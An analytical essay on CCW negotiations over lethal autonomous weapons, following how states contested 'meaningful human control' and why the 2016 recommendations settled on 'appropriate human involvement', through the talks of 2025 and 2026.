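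In 2015 Pakistan said that it was "equally confused" by the concept and asked whether a machine should have the power to take human life. The next day it asked whether it was not counter-intuitive to expect people to keep making decisions based on information from machines if machines take over more of the critical decisions. An operator may know only what the software has reported about the target. She can still approve or refuse the attack, but the software has already done most of the analysis. Pakistan added that a human decision, right or wrong, would at least be a conscious one.

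By April 2016 Pakistan viewed the term "meaningful human control" a little more favourably. It noted that the term had "gained some traction" and provided "an approach to the weaponization of increasingly autonomous technologies", but said it did not meet the technological, legal and moral requirements (Wareham).

An engineer cannot tell from the phrase "meaningful human control" alone how reliable a weapon's sensors must be or what to show on the operator's screen. Nor can a lawyer tell which previously lawful attacks are now unlawful. The moral requirement is the hardest to meet, because Pakistan thought it unethical to leave life-and-death decisions to machines, and knowing how well people must supervise a machine does not settle whether it may choose whom to kill. Pakistan defined autonomy simply as the "ability to select targets", so it could describe what it wanted to ban without deciding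 what "meaningful" meant.

### China on silence, Belarus on translation

China objected to how others were counting support. In April 2015 it acknowledged the support for meaningful human control but said this did not mean that the states that had not spoken were also in favour (Wareham). Only 18 of the 90 states attending had expressed interest in the concept in the opening debate. Later that week China pointed out that few developing countries were in the room and that it was difficult to know what the majority thought.

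A delegation may be silent because it agrees, because it objects but would rather not say so, or because its capital has sent no instructions. China was therefore right that campaigners could not count the silent states as supporters, though nobody could count them as opponents either. The point also suited China, which had not stated a clear position. In 2016 it declined to define LAWS and asked whether delegates could find something "agreeable to all" on the weapons' functions, characteristics, targets and uses.

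China called the prospect of "cold-blooded killing" by autonomous weapons "worrisome" and thought that developing countries without such weapons would become the victims. In the session on ethics, it said that delegates could not assume that existing IHL automatically applied to an entirely new phenomenon, since that assumption could legitimise the weapons. When lawyers told the meeting that weapons reviews were enough, China asked why states had needed the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if the duty to review weapons already existed.

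This was a good question, since states have often banned weapons that national reviews might in theory have stopped. But China's own proposal was at least as vague as the phrase it questioned. At the second and third meetings, China suggested that states "preemptively ban certain evil weapons", and Wareham's reports do not record it saying which weapons it meant.

In 2014 Belarus said that the NGOs' expression "man in the loop" was difficult to translate into Russian. The expression is an engineering metaphor in which information passes from the machine to a person and back. A translator who cannot use the metaphor has to explain it, and must then decide whether the person approves each attack or only watches and can intervene. English speakers can use the expression without deciding this, but the parties to a treaty would have to decide it because they would need the text to mean the same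 thing in several languages. A year later Belarus agreed with France that delegates needed to "shed more light" on meaningful human control.

### Article 36 defends an open term

The NGO Article 36 did not claim that its phrase had a settled meaning. Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, called it a "policy formulation" that different actors had used in different ways. The NGO argued that governments could agree on what they risked losing before agreeing on exactly how to preserve it. Its representative described the concept as "a way of structuring debate" about autonomous weapons in *Remarks to session on ‘Characteristics of LAWS’* (2015). Two days later Article 36 (2015) asked states to hold focused discussions on meaningful human control, which would have given them a chance to work out what the phrase meant.

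In *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* (2015), Article 36 also argued that control was a fairer subject than technology, because human deliberation and control matter to every state, whereas only a few may ever have access to advanced military technology. A small country without a robotics industry, for example, can still say what it expects a commander to know before attacking.

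Open terms are common in the law of war. The rules on proportionality and precautions depend on the words "excessive" and "feasible", neither of which sets a numerical threshold. States accepted these rules anyway and left commanders, lawyers and courts to apply them. But a commander applying the word "excessive" at least knows to compare the expected harm with the expected military advantage, whereas the phrase "meaningful human control" does not by itself specify what she should consider.

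In April 2016, Moyes tried to make "meaningful human control" more precise by listing four elements: predictable technology, accurate information, timely human judgment and action, and accountability.

Suppose a navy leaves an armed underwater vehicle at the entrance to a harbour for ten days, programmed to attack any enemy submarine its software recognises by sound. For the technology to be predictable, the navy must have tested the vehicle in similar water and must know how often it mistakes a trawler for a submarine. For the information to be accurate, the commander must know which friendly and civilian vessels will pass. For judgment and action to be timely, someone must reconsider the mission as things change and be able to stop it. Radio signals do not travel far under water, so the vehicle may have to surface regularly for new instructions. Finally, someone must answer for the attack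 if the vehicle sinks the wrong vessel.

On the fourth day, a research submarine from a neutral country arrives without notice, so the commander's information is now wrong. She may be able to call the vehicle off in time if it surfaces every six hours, but not if it stays down for the full ten days. Two governments could then argue about how long the vehicle may go between orders instead of about the word "meaningful".

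### How far the reply succeeds

Moyes's list answers much of France's complaint, because it gives the phrase some content and its first element is predictability, which France had wanted to discuss. But it contains no thresholds for deciding how many trawlers the software may misidentify or whether six hours is too long. Governments could negotiate such thresholds for particular kinds of weapon. If each government set its own instead, two navies could apply the same four elements and reach opposite conclusions about the same vehicle.

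The list partly addresses India's concerns. Varma had asked how the various forms of human involvement would apply from a weapon's conception to its use, and the list covers the technology, the planning, the attack and what follows it. But it does not deal with the technology gap, and might even widen it. A rich navy with test ranges, satellites and good charts can more easily show that its technology is predictable and its information accurate than a poor one can. A rule based on the list could therefore permit the vehicle to the country that already has the advantage and deny it to the neighbour. India did not make this argument, but it follows from India's concern about the technology gap.

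Article 36, the NGO, tried to reassure governments that shared Pakistan's worry. It denied that its concept was a framework for developing autonomous weapons, and said it would be very difficult to show that anyone could ensure meaningful human control over fully autonomous ones. It expected the focused discussions it proposed to lead to a prohibition. Whatever Article 36 intended, it could not decide how governments would use its words. The Dutch government, for example, built a national policy on the phrase while maintaining that existing law was sufficient. This was close to what Pakistan had feared, so its suspicion was reasonable.

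Whether the list meets Pakistan's moral objection depends on how strictly one reads "timely human judgment". In 2014 Article 36 told the meeting that the principles of humanity can require "deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings, over individual attacks". If judgment means this kind of reasoning, the commander must consider each submarine and its crew before the vehicle fires, and she, rather than the vehicle, decides who dies. On a looser reading, she only has to decide every six hours that the mission should continue. The wording of the list allows the looser reading, which Pakistan would have little reason to accept.

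Belarus would find the four elements easier to translate than "man in the loop", since they use ordinary words for things that a commander has or does. Clearer wording would not answer China's complaint, because only the states that stayed silent can say whether they support the phrase.

### The four governments in 2025 and 2026

France kept its narrow definition of LAWS but gradually accepted rules for other weapons. When the GGE first met in 2017, France and Italy argued that the subject was only future technology, while Egypt thought it could include existing systems (Reaching Critical Will). France (2021) later reserved the term "fully" autonomous for weapons that could act without any human supervision or link to a chain of command. France's Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* distinguishes these from partially autonomous weapons,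 which remain under human control. Under the committee's definition, LAWS must be able to change their own rules of operation. War on the Rocks calls the narrowness of this definition its most important aspect.

In its reply to the General Assembly's request for views, France (2024) supported an instrument that could be a CCW protocol. It wanted a "two-tier approach", which usually means prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, to preserve "sufficient human control". The forty border vehicles would probably belong to the second tier, so France would now want rules for weapons that its 2016 account left out. France's objection to "meaningful" applies equally to "sufficient". France's *Working Paper* (2024), submitted to the CCW's annual meeting, calls the convention the most appropriate forum for this work.

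India has become more willing to define terms. In its *Statements during GGE LAWS March 2025* (2025), India asked for a "narrow, specific and precise" understanding of "lethal". The instrument would cover a weapon only if its makers had specifically designed it to be able to kill and someone then used it in a way that killed. A robot built to clear mines would not be covered, even if a soldier found a way to kill people with it. India described autonomy as a continuum closely linked to "the degree of human oversight and control". Ten years earlier it had doubted that anyone could tell oversight from control, and it now uses the two words together to measure autonomy. Its definition is open to the charge that India made in 2016, since a narrow meaning of "lethal" leaves more weapons outside the rules.

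In a working paper for the GGE, India said that ultimate responsibility for using LAWS always rests with the human operator or user. This position assigns accountability but does not establish whether that person could have prevented an attack. India also prefers to keep discussion of the subject in established forums. According to NDTV, India's representative told a UN session that the growing number of separate military AI initiatives carried a "real risk of fragmentation" and competing rulebooks.

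None of the four governments blocked the mandate that the CCW's parties adopted in November 2026. The mandate is a modest result for Pakistan, which in 2014 had asked for formal talks on a binding treaty and "not just endless discussions". China could accept the mandate without saying which autonomous weapons it wants to ban.

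## From national statements to the wording agreed in 2016

France, India, Pakistan and China criticised "meaningful human control" in 2014 and 2015, but other governments could keep using the phrase because nobody was trying to write a common text. In April 2016 the delegates tried to write one. They needed consensus, so any state could keep a phrase out, and after four drafts they accepted a text that refers to "appropriate human involvement".

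| Stage | Who had to accept the wording | What it contained about the role of people |
|---|---|---|
| National statements, 2014–2016 | The government that made the statement | Whatever that government chose |
| Chair's report, 2014 | The chair alone | Many speakers thought "meaningful human control" could be useful, and others wanted further study |
| Mandates, November 2014 and November 2015 | All the parties, by consensus | Nothing |
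| Recommendations, April 2016 | The expert meeting, by consensus | "Views on appropriate human involvement" are of critical importance |
| Review Conference decision, December 2016 | All the parties, by consensus | Only a reference to the April recommendations |

### Counting the supporters

The most detailed count comes from the opening debate of 13 April 2015, in which 32 states spoke. Wareham recorded 18 of them, or 56%, as interested in "meaningful human control". Her footnote names 19 states, but Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers includes only 18 of these and omits Greece, so the figure is probably right and the footnote wrong. Greece joined the discussion later in the week, which may be why the footnote includes it.

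Wareham's other figure, two-thirds of the speakers, would be 21 or 22 states and includes those that asked for "effective" or "adequate" control. Later on the day of the debate, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch had told the delegates that "nearly two-thirds" of the government statements cited the need to keep meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions". The two figures are hardly independent, since Goose and Wareham worked for the same organisation. If they used the same notes, Wareham's later wording was more accurate, because some of the governments Goose counted had not used the word "meaningful".

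Wareham counted different things to reach the totals of 21 and 18. A delegate who asks for more discussion of "meaningful human control" is interested in the concept, even if she doubts that anyone needs it. Another who insists on "effective" control accepts the need but may have no interest in the campaign's phrase. Neither group has to contain the other, so the difference of three is a poor estimate of how many governments wanted human control under another name.

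A count of opening statements also leaves out every state that did not make one. In 2014 Norway had defined autonomous weapons by their lack of meaningful human control, but it did not speak in the opening debate of 2015. India and Russia did not speak in that debate either, but both questioned the phrase later that week.

The percentage also depends on the denominator. Eighteen states were 56% of the speakers, 31% of the 58 states that had publicly stated a view on autonomous weapons since 2013, and 20% of the 90 states attending. A campaigner could therefore truthfully report majority support among those who spoke, and a sceptical diplomat that four-fifths of the delegations attending had not expressed interest in that debate.

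Critics of the phrase "meaningful human control" also said that many others shared their view. On the first day of the 2016 meeting, Meier told the delegates that the United States had heard "many delegations and experts" call the term subjective, but he did not say how many or name any of them.

The evidence for 2016 is less exact. Wareham wrote only that "several speakers" in that year's opening exchange affirmed the need for meaningful human control over targeting and attack. Acheson (2016) reported in *Seeking action on autonomous weapons* that most delegates who spoke agreed that people must always be responsible for the use of force. That claim is weaker than it may appear, because a state can hold a commander responsible for an attack she could not control.

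Acheson (2016), *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons*, written after the meeting, gives a broader estimate. She found that a majority of the 67 states that had ever spoken on the subject were concerned about these weapons, and that a majority of the concerned states thought some form of human control necessary. Both statements would be true if 34 states were concerned and 18 of those wanted human control, although the 18 would be only 27% of the total. Acheson evidently thought support was much wider, since she also wrote that most states appeared to favour keeping human control, but her two majorities do not establish that by themselves.

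These counts suggest that many governments from several regions wanted people to keep control of weapons, and hardly anyone defended the opposite view. Goose noted in 2015 that no government had said its armed forces needed fully autonomous weapons or that it was actively pursuing them. But delegates could praise human control in an opening statement without giving anything up, so the counts cannot show how many governments would have accepted the phrase in a text that might later limit their weapons.

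Goose told the delegates that requiring meaningful human control amounted to banning fully autonomous weapons, although many "do not seem to grasp" this. By that reasoning, about 20 governments had endorsed a ban that morning, but Wareham found that only Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan asked for one in the debate. Some of the others may have missed the implication, but governments such as the Netherlands and Switzerland had thought about the matter carefully and did not accept it, so Goose could not fairly count them as supporters of a ban.

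### What the chairs reported

Governments used the phrase "meaningful human control" in several ways at the first meeting. According to Article 36's *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014), the meeting's French chair, Simon-Michel, wrote in his summary that the notion "could be useful" for dealing with autonomy, a point he attributed to "many interventions". He added that others thought the concept needed further study.

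This summary was carefully worded. An intervention is a single speech or comment, and one delegation may make several in a week, so "many interventions" could come from fairly few states. The sentence also describes meaningful human control as a concept that might help delegates think about autonomy. A government could agree with that and still reject any duty to keep such control. Simon-Michel listed a ban separately, as one of four options for moving forward.

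*Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014), by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, describes the chair's report as reflecting an "emerging consensus" around meaningful human control. That was too strong, because the chair had recorded disagreement about whether the concept was ready for use. The article also uses the term "common ground", which fits the evidence better.

That November, Article 36 quoted the chair's sentence at the annual meeting of the CCW's parties to argue for the principle of meaningful human control. The NGO had brought the phrase to Geneva in its own papers and could now cite a French ambassador's report to show that governments had taken it up. In the same statement, it acknowledged that governments were also speaking of "adequate" or "sufficient" control and of "human judgement", and said it would be useful to know what they meant by these terms.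 At the 2015 expert meeting, according to Article 36's own record, its representative claimed only that meaningful human control "does seem to have some currency" in the debate.

Biontino, the German ambassador who chaired the next two meetings, wrote a much longer report in 2015. He presented the 27-page text to delegates on the last day, for delivery to the parties' annual meeting in November. His 2016 draft was 16 pages long. During that week he had summarized the previous day's discussion aloud, usually before a session, and he based the draft on these summaries. China, India, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom commented on it on Friday afternoon, but the meeting did not adopt it because Biontino had prepared it in his personal capacity.

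A chair working on these terms can record a disputed phrase because nobody else has to endorse it. Even a state that asked for corrections can later say the text was only the chair's.

Biontino gave his own view of the common ground on the first day of the 2016 meeting. According to Wareham, he said there was a shared perception that "lethal force should not be delegated to machines without possibility of human intervention". This was very close to the condition Germany had set for its own forces in 2015. Both were less demanding than "meaningful human control", because an operator with a five-second veto would satisfy them.

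*Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), an account of a meeting that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held near Geneva that March, describes broad agreement among government experts that people must retain "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control over weapons and the use of force. By listing all three adjectives, the ICRC could report agreement on human control without claiming that governments had agreed on what to call it. Biontino had done something similar by avoiding all three. Neither approach would help delegates who had to choose the wording of a joint text.

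### Two mandates without the phrase

The chair's 2014 report had little visible effect on the mandate that followed. In November the parties agreed to meet for up to five days the next April, and again described the subject as questions about "emerging technologies" in the area of LAWS. The mandate, reproduced by UNODA, does not mention human control, although the chair, Simon-Michel, had reported that many speakers found the concept useful. Article 36 and the roboticists' group ICRAC asked for closer discussion of the concept at a campaign event during the parties' annual meeting that November, according to Reaching Critical Will (2014).

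The mandate left out the phrase "meaningful human control" but was broad enough to allow discussion of control. Leaving it out also avoided an argument, because India and the United States had both hesitated over the phrase in May and would have had to consent to a mandate that named it. The mandate described its subject as a kind of technology, so the parties could renew the talks without deciding what was wrong with that technology.

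A year later the parties made one important change, adding a sentence that let the experts make recommendations to the Review Conference by consensus. UNODA quotes the sentence in full. Ravinatha Aryasinha, the Sri Lankan ambassador who presided over the annual meeting, secured agreement on the addition. The other changes were small. The delegates would now "discuss further" the same questions, and the chair would report "in his personal capacity", without the earlier requirement that his report objectively reflect the discussions.

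Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning and killer robots* (2015) reports that the campaign considered the new mandate essentially the same as before but welcomed this sentence because it implied that the experts were working towards a concrete outcome. The campaign had wanted something more ambitious, but the sentence let delegates produce a text with more authority than a chair's report and gave each of them a veto over it.

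In December 2015, campaigners met Biontino and other diplomats in Geneva and proposed that he make meaningful human control a theme of every session. In the programme for April 2016, the concept instead shared an afternoon session on definitions with two other approaches, human judgment and numerical indicators of autonomy. Delegates still raised it throughout the week, as they had at the earlier meetings.

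### How consensus changed the bargaining

The April 2016 meeting worked by consensus, so the chair needed wording that every delegation would accept. A vote could have shown whether a majority wanted "meaningful human control". Under consensus, one state that preferred no text could block the phrase even if forty others strongly supported it. Wording that no delegation liked could still be adopted if every delegation preferred it to having no text.

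Under the consensus rule, Austria or Mexico could have blocked a text that left out "meaningful human control", just as the United States could have blocked one that included it. But these states had different things to lose if the meeting failed. In the opening exchange, most states supported a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), and none spoke against it. The campaign's allies wanted the group because they hoped it would lead to a treaty. Blocking the recommendations over a phrase would have risked the process in which they meant to argue for it.

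Russia was in a stronger position because it wanted less. It regarded more formal discussions as premature, so it would have lost little if the meeting had failed. Jeangène Vilmer (2016), who took part in the meeting and had earlier written on the subject for France's policy planning staff, describes Russia's attitude in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, an English version of his French essay on the talks. He reports that Russia had let it be known that it wanted only a "discussion", and that it did not rule out withdrawing if the process moved towards a binding instrument. A chair who took that warning seriously had good reason to keep anything that looked like a new duty out of the text.

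The campaign's counts of interested states were therefore of limited use that week. Eighteen states, or even fifty, could not outvote a reluctant government, though they might persuade it that it was isolated.

### Four drafts in four days

The official programme listed "possible adoption of consensual recommendations" for Friday 15 April. According to a footnote, the chair would present a draft as early as convenient, and the parties would then consult on it informally (UNODA (2016)). Biontino had told delegates on Monday that everyone present could join the consultations and that he was also willing to meet delegations separately.

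Biontino's first draft was circulated on Tuesday morning while campaigners were making their opening statements, which asked for stronger action than the draft proposed. Wareham remarked drily that this "did not escape attention". Biontino told the delegates that every element came from the previous year's discussions or from the day before. Presenting the draft as a summary of what they had already said may have made it harder for them to object to it as a new proposal.

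Three off-the-record rounds of consultation followed, on Wednesday evening and during the lunch breaks on Thursday and Friday, and took more than four hours. Wareham attended with other campaigners, and at the first round she asked governments to "retain clear language on human control". She may have said "retain" because an early draft contained clearer language than the final one, although she might also have been repeating the campaign's usual demand. Biontino issued three versions before the delegates accepted a fourth late on Friday.

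Participants have described some of the changes to the text. Jeangène Vilmer writes that the first draft referred to a "common understanding" because most delegations agreed that LAWS did not yet exist. Pakistan disputed this, and ICRAC maintained that several states were developing them. Whether states were developing LAWS matters for the pace of the talks, because a government can more easily postpone rules for a weapon that nobody is building.

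Delegates also disagreed about whether to call the CCW "the appropriate forum" for dealing with LAWS, as the first draft did. Algeria, Austria, Brazil, Cuba, Ecuador, Mexico and New Zealand wanted "an appropriate forum", so that governments could also take the subject elsewhere. Jeangène Vilmer saw this as part of a strategy to move the debate to bodies more open to a ban, such as the Human Rights Council, and advised France to guard against such "leakage". In the agreed text, the delegates described LAWS as one of the CCW's priorities and said they would continue the work "while not prejudging discussions in other fora". This gave governments that wanted to keep the subject in the CCW a commitment to continue there, while leaving those that distrusted its consensus rule free to pursue the subject elsewhere.

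At the closing session, India said it was "willing to live with" the passage on weapons reviews if the delegates added "in the context of LAWS", and they agreed. Without those words, a government might have cited the passage to support a duty to review weapons of every kind. India may have wanted to prevent that, since Jeangène Vilmer writes that the obligation to conduct reviews is generally accepted except by India and China.

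Biontino's team introduced the expression "appropriate human involvement" to describe the role of people. Jeangène Vilmer explains that it was more neutral than the existing phrases because no delegation had used it before. A government could accept it without appearing to concede to a rival.

### What "appropriate human involvement" commits states to

In his closing remarks, Biontino called the phrase a "rapprochement" between meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment. The adjective, "appropriate", came from the American standard, but the noun came from neither side and has a much wider meaning than "control" or "judgment".

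An army might put an automatic gun on a tower beside its border. A programmer has trained the software to recognise people carrying rifles, a mechanic loads the gun, and an officer switches it on at dusk and goes to bed. That night it shoots a farmer carrying a spade. All three were involved in his death, but none of them controlled the shot in the sense campaigners meant, because nobody was watching. An American lawyer might also find that the officer had used poor judgment. To decide whether the involvement was appropriate, governments would have to say which person matters and what that person must know and do. They had already failed to answer those questions about control.

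Jai Galliott, who addressed the meeting's session on security that Friday morning, argued that humans can keep meaningful control of a weapon even if they are not involved in the decision to use lethal force. He wanted a mechanism to hold designers, engineers and others accountable for the systems they helped to develop. The gun on the tower is the opposite case, with plenty of human involvement but very little control. Replacing "control" with "involvement" therefore changes the meaning of a phrase as well as softening it.

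The rest of the sentence is weaker still. The delegates recorded a general understanding that views on two matters were "of critical importance" and needed more discussion: "appropriate human involvement" where "lethal force" is concerned, and the "issue" of delegating the use of such force. They called governments' views about human involvement critically important, but did not say that people must be involved, or how. Even a state that thought a machine could properly select and kill a soldier by itself could have joined the consensus without changing its view.

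The wording on delegation softened over five days. On Monday, Biontino described a shared perception that states should not delegate lethal force to machines without the possibility of human intervention. By Friday, the wording referred to delegation as an "issue" on which views were important. Biontino's Monday remark was an oral summary and may never have been in a draft, so the change does not prove that any state removed a prohibition from the text. It does show that the states did not all agree to include a view the chair believed they shared.

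The sentence also covers only "lethal force". Switzerland had questioned that limit during the week because weapons can also be used against property, and an autonomous system that destroyed an empty power station would also raise questions about human control.

In this text, the parties collectively treated the human role as essential to the subject for the first time, since both earlier mandates had left it out. A delegation that wanted to spend the next round of talks on sensors and software alone would now have to explain why it was ignoring something it had called critically important. Biontino's word "rapprochement" is fair if it means that both camps had agreed to keep discussing the same subject, but they had not moved closer on how much control people should have.

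### Who was dissatisfied

Biontino gavelled the recommendations through at about 5:50 on Friday evening. Several governments had already made clear that they were accepting the text without enthusiasm. China was not satisfied with it but "could live with it". Cuba, which wanted a ban, accepted it as a compromise, and Russia stressed that the recommendations were informal.

The campaign objected mainly to the task proposed for the new group. Under the proposed text, the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a GGE, which would explore and agree on "possible recommendations on options". Acheson called this unambitious, given how fast the technology was developing and how urgent it was to keep meaningful human control. That seems fair, because the group could meet for years and fulfil its task by recommending that governments consider several options, without choosing any of them itself.

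Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, asked whether states would be "formally discussing to discuss or to negotiate". It pointed out that broad discussions suit governments still learning about a subject, while narrow ones suit governments that want to regulate something specific. The list of topics agreed in April was very broad. Besides law and ethics, it covered regional and global stability, the threshold for armed conflict, arms races, proliferation to non-state groups and cyber operations. The group was also to identify the characteristics of LAWS and develop a working definition. States would have to divide their time between human involvement and all of these topics.

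The amount of meeting time also disappointed the campaign. Many delegations supported a proposal for about six weeks of meetings over 2017 and 2018. The delegates could not settle the length in April, so they again agreed on the word "appropriate", putting "appropriate period of time" in a footnote and leaving the length to further consultations.

At a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, held from 31 August to 2 September, the campaign used the compromise wording to press governments to state their views. Its speaker reminded them that the campaign agreed on the "critical importance" of "hearing" views on appropriate human involvement (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2016). The campaign had cleverly added the word "hearing", which implied that governments ought to say what their views were. Some of the states with the most advanced weapons had said very little about how much control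 they required. The speaker also asked for as much meeting time as possible in 2017.

Biontino presented his report to the same preparatory meeting on 1 September. According to Reaching Critical Will's *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* (2016), the widespread support for a GGE was the highlight of the week.

### The Review Conference creates the group

The Fifth Review Conference met in Geneva from 12 to 16 December 2016 under Tehmina Janjua, the ambassador of Pakistan, whose government had been the first to call for a ban. On the last day the parties agreed to establish an open-ended GGE, in which any interested state could take part. They appointed Amandeep Singh Gill of India to chair it and scheduled it to meet for ten days in 2017.

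The conference treated the earlier texts differently. In its Final Declaration, the parties welcomed the three informal meetings but only took "note of" the reports that the chairs had submitted under their own responsibility. Diplomats use "takes note" to acknowledge a document without approving its contents, so Ambassador Simon-Michel's sentence about the usefulness of meaningful human control remained his own summary.

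The parties gave the April recommendations more weight, telling the new group to work "adhering to the agreed recommendations" and to submit a report consistent with them. Their decision does not mention control, judgment or involvement, so the compromise wording of April entered the group's instructions only through this reference. A delegate who wanted to discuss human control could cite that wording, but another who objected to "meaningful" could reply that the parties had agreed on a different expression.

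The group was to meet in April 2017 if the parties had met all the financial conditions by 1 March, or otherwise in August, and then again in November. Only the November session took place, so the group met for five days that year instead of ten. The parties gave it ten days for 2018. Over the two years it met for about three weeks, half the time many delegations had supported in April 2016.

The instructions continued to apply after that first year. In the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), the parties' annual meeting again cited the decision and its attached recommendations. According to a later United Nations document, the mandate for 2018 required the group to follow both and to adopt its report by consensus. Each state therefore kept the power over the group's wording that it had held during Biontino's consultations.

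In 2021 the group was still looking for agreement on "possible recommendations on options". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists four options that delegations proposed that year: a binding treaty, a political declaration, clarification of how to apply existing law, and no further legal measures. Simon-Michel had also reported four options in 2014. After three sessions in 2021, the members could not agree on how to reflect their discussions in conclusions, an outcome Acheson had anticipated when criticising the mandate.

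### The wording before the parties in 2026

Governments have since returned to the words that Biontino avoided. One of the two standards that over 70 states supported in March 2026, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", combines the rival terms. It also makes what is appropriate depend on the circumstances, as the United States had long argued. American diplomats nevertheless rejected "human control", and before the group adopted its report in September, it reportedly dropped the requirement for human review of targets chosen by artificial intelligence. The talks, which the Review Conference extended until 2028, still work by consensus, so any party can again block wording on human control.
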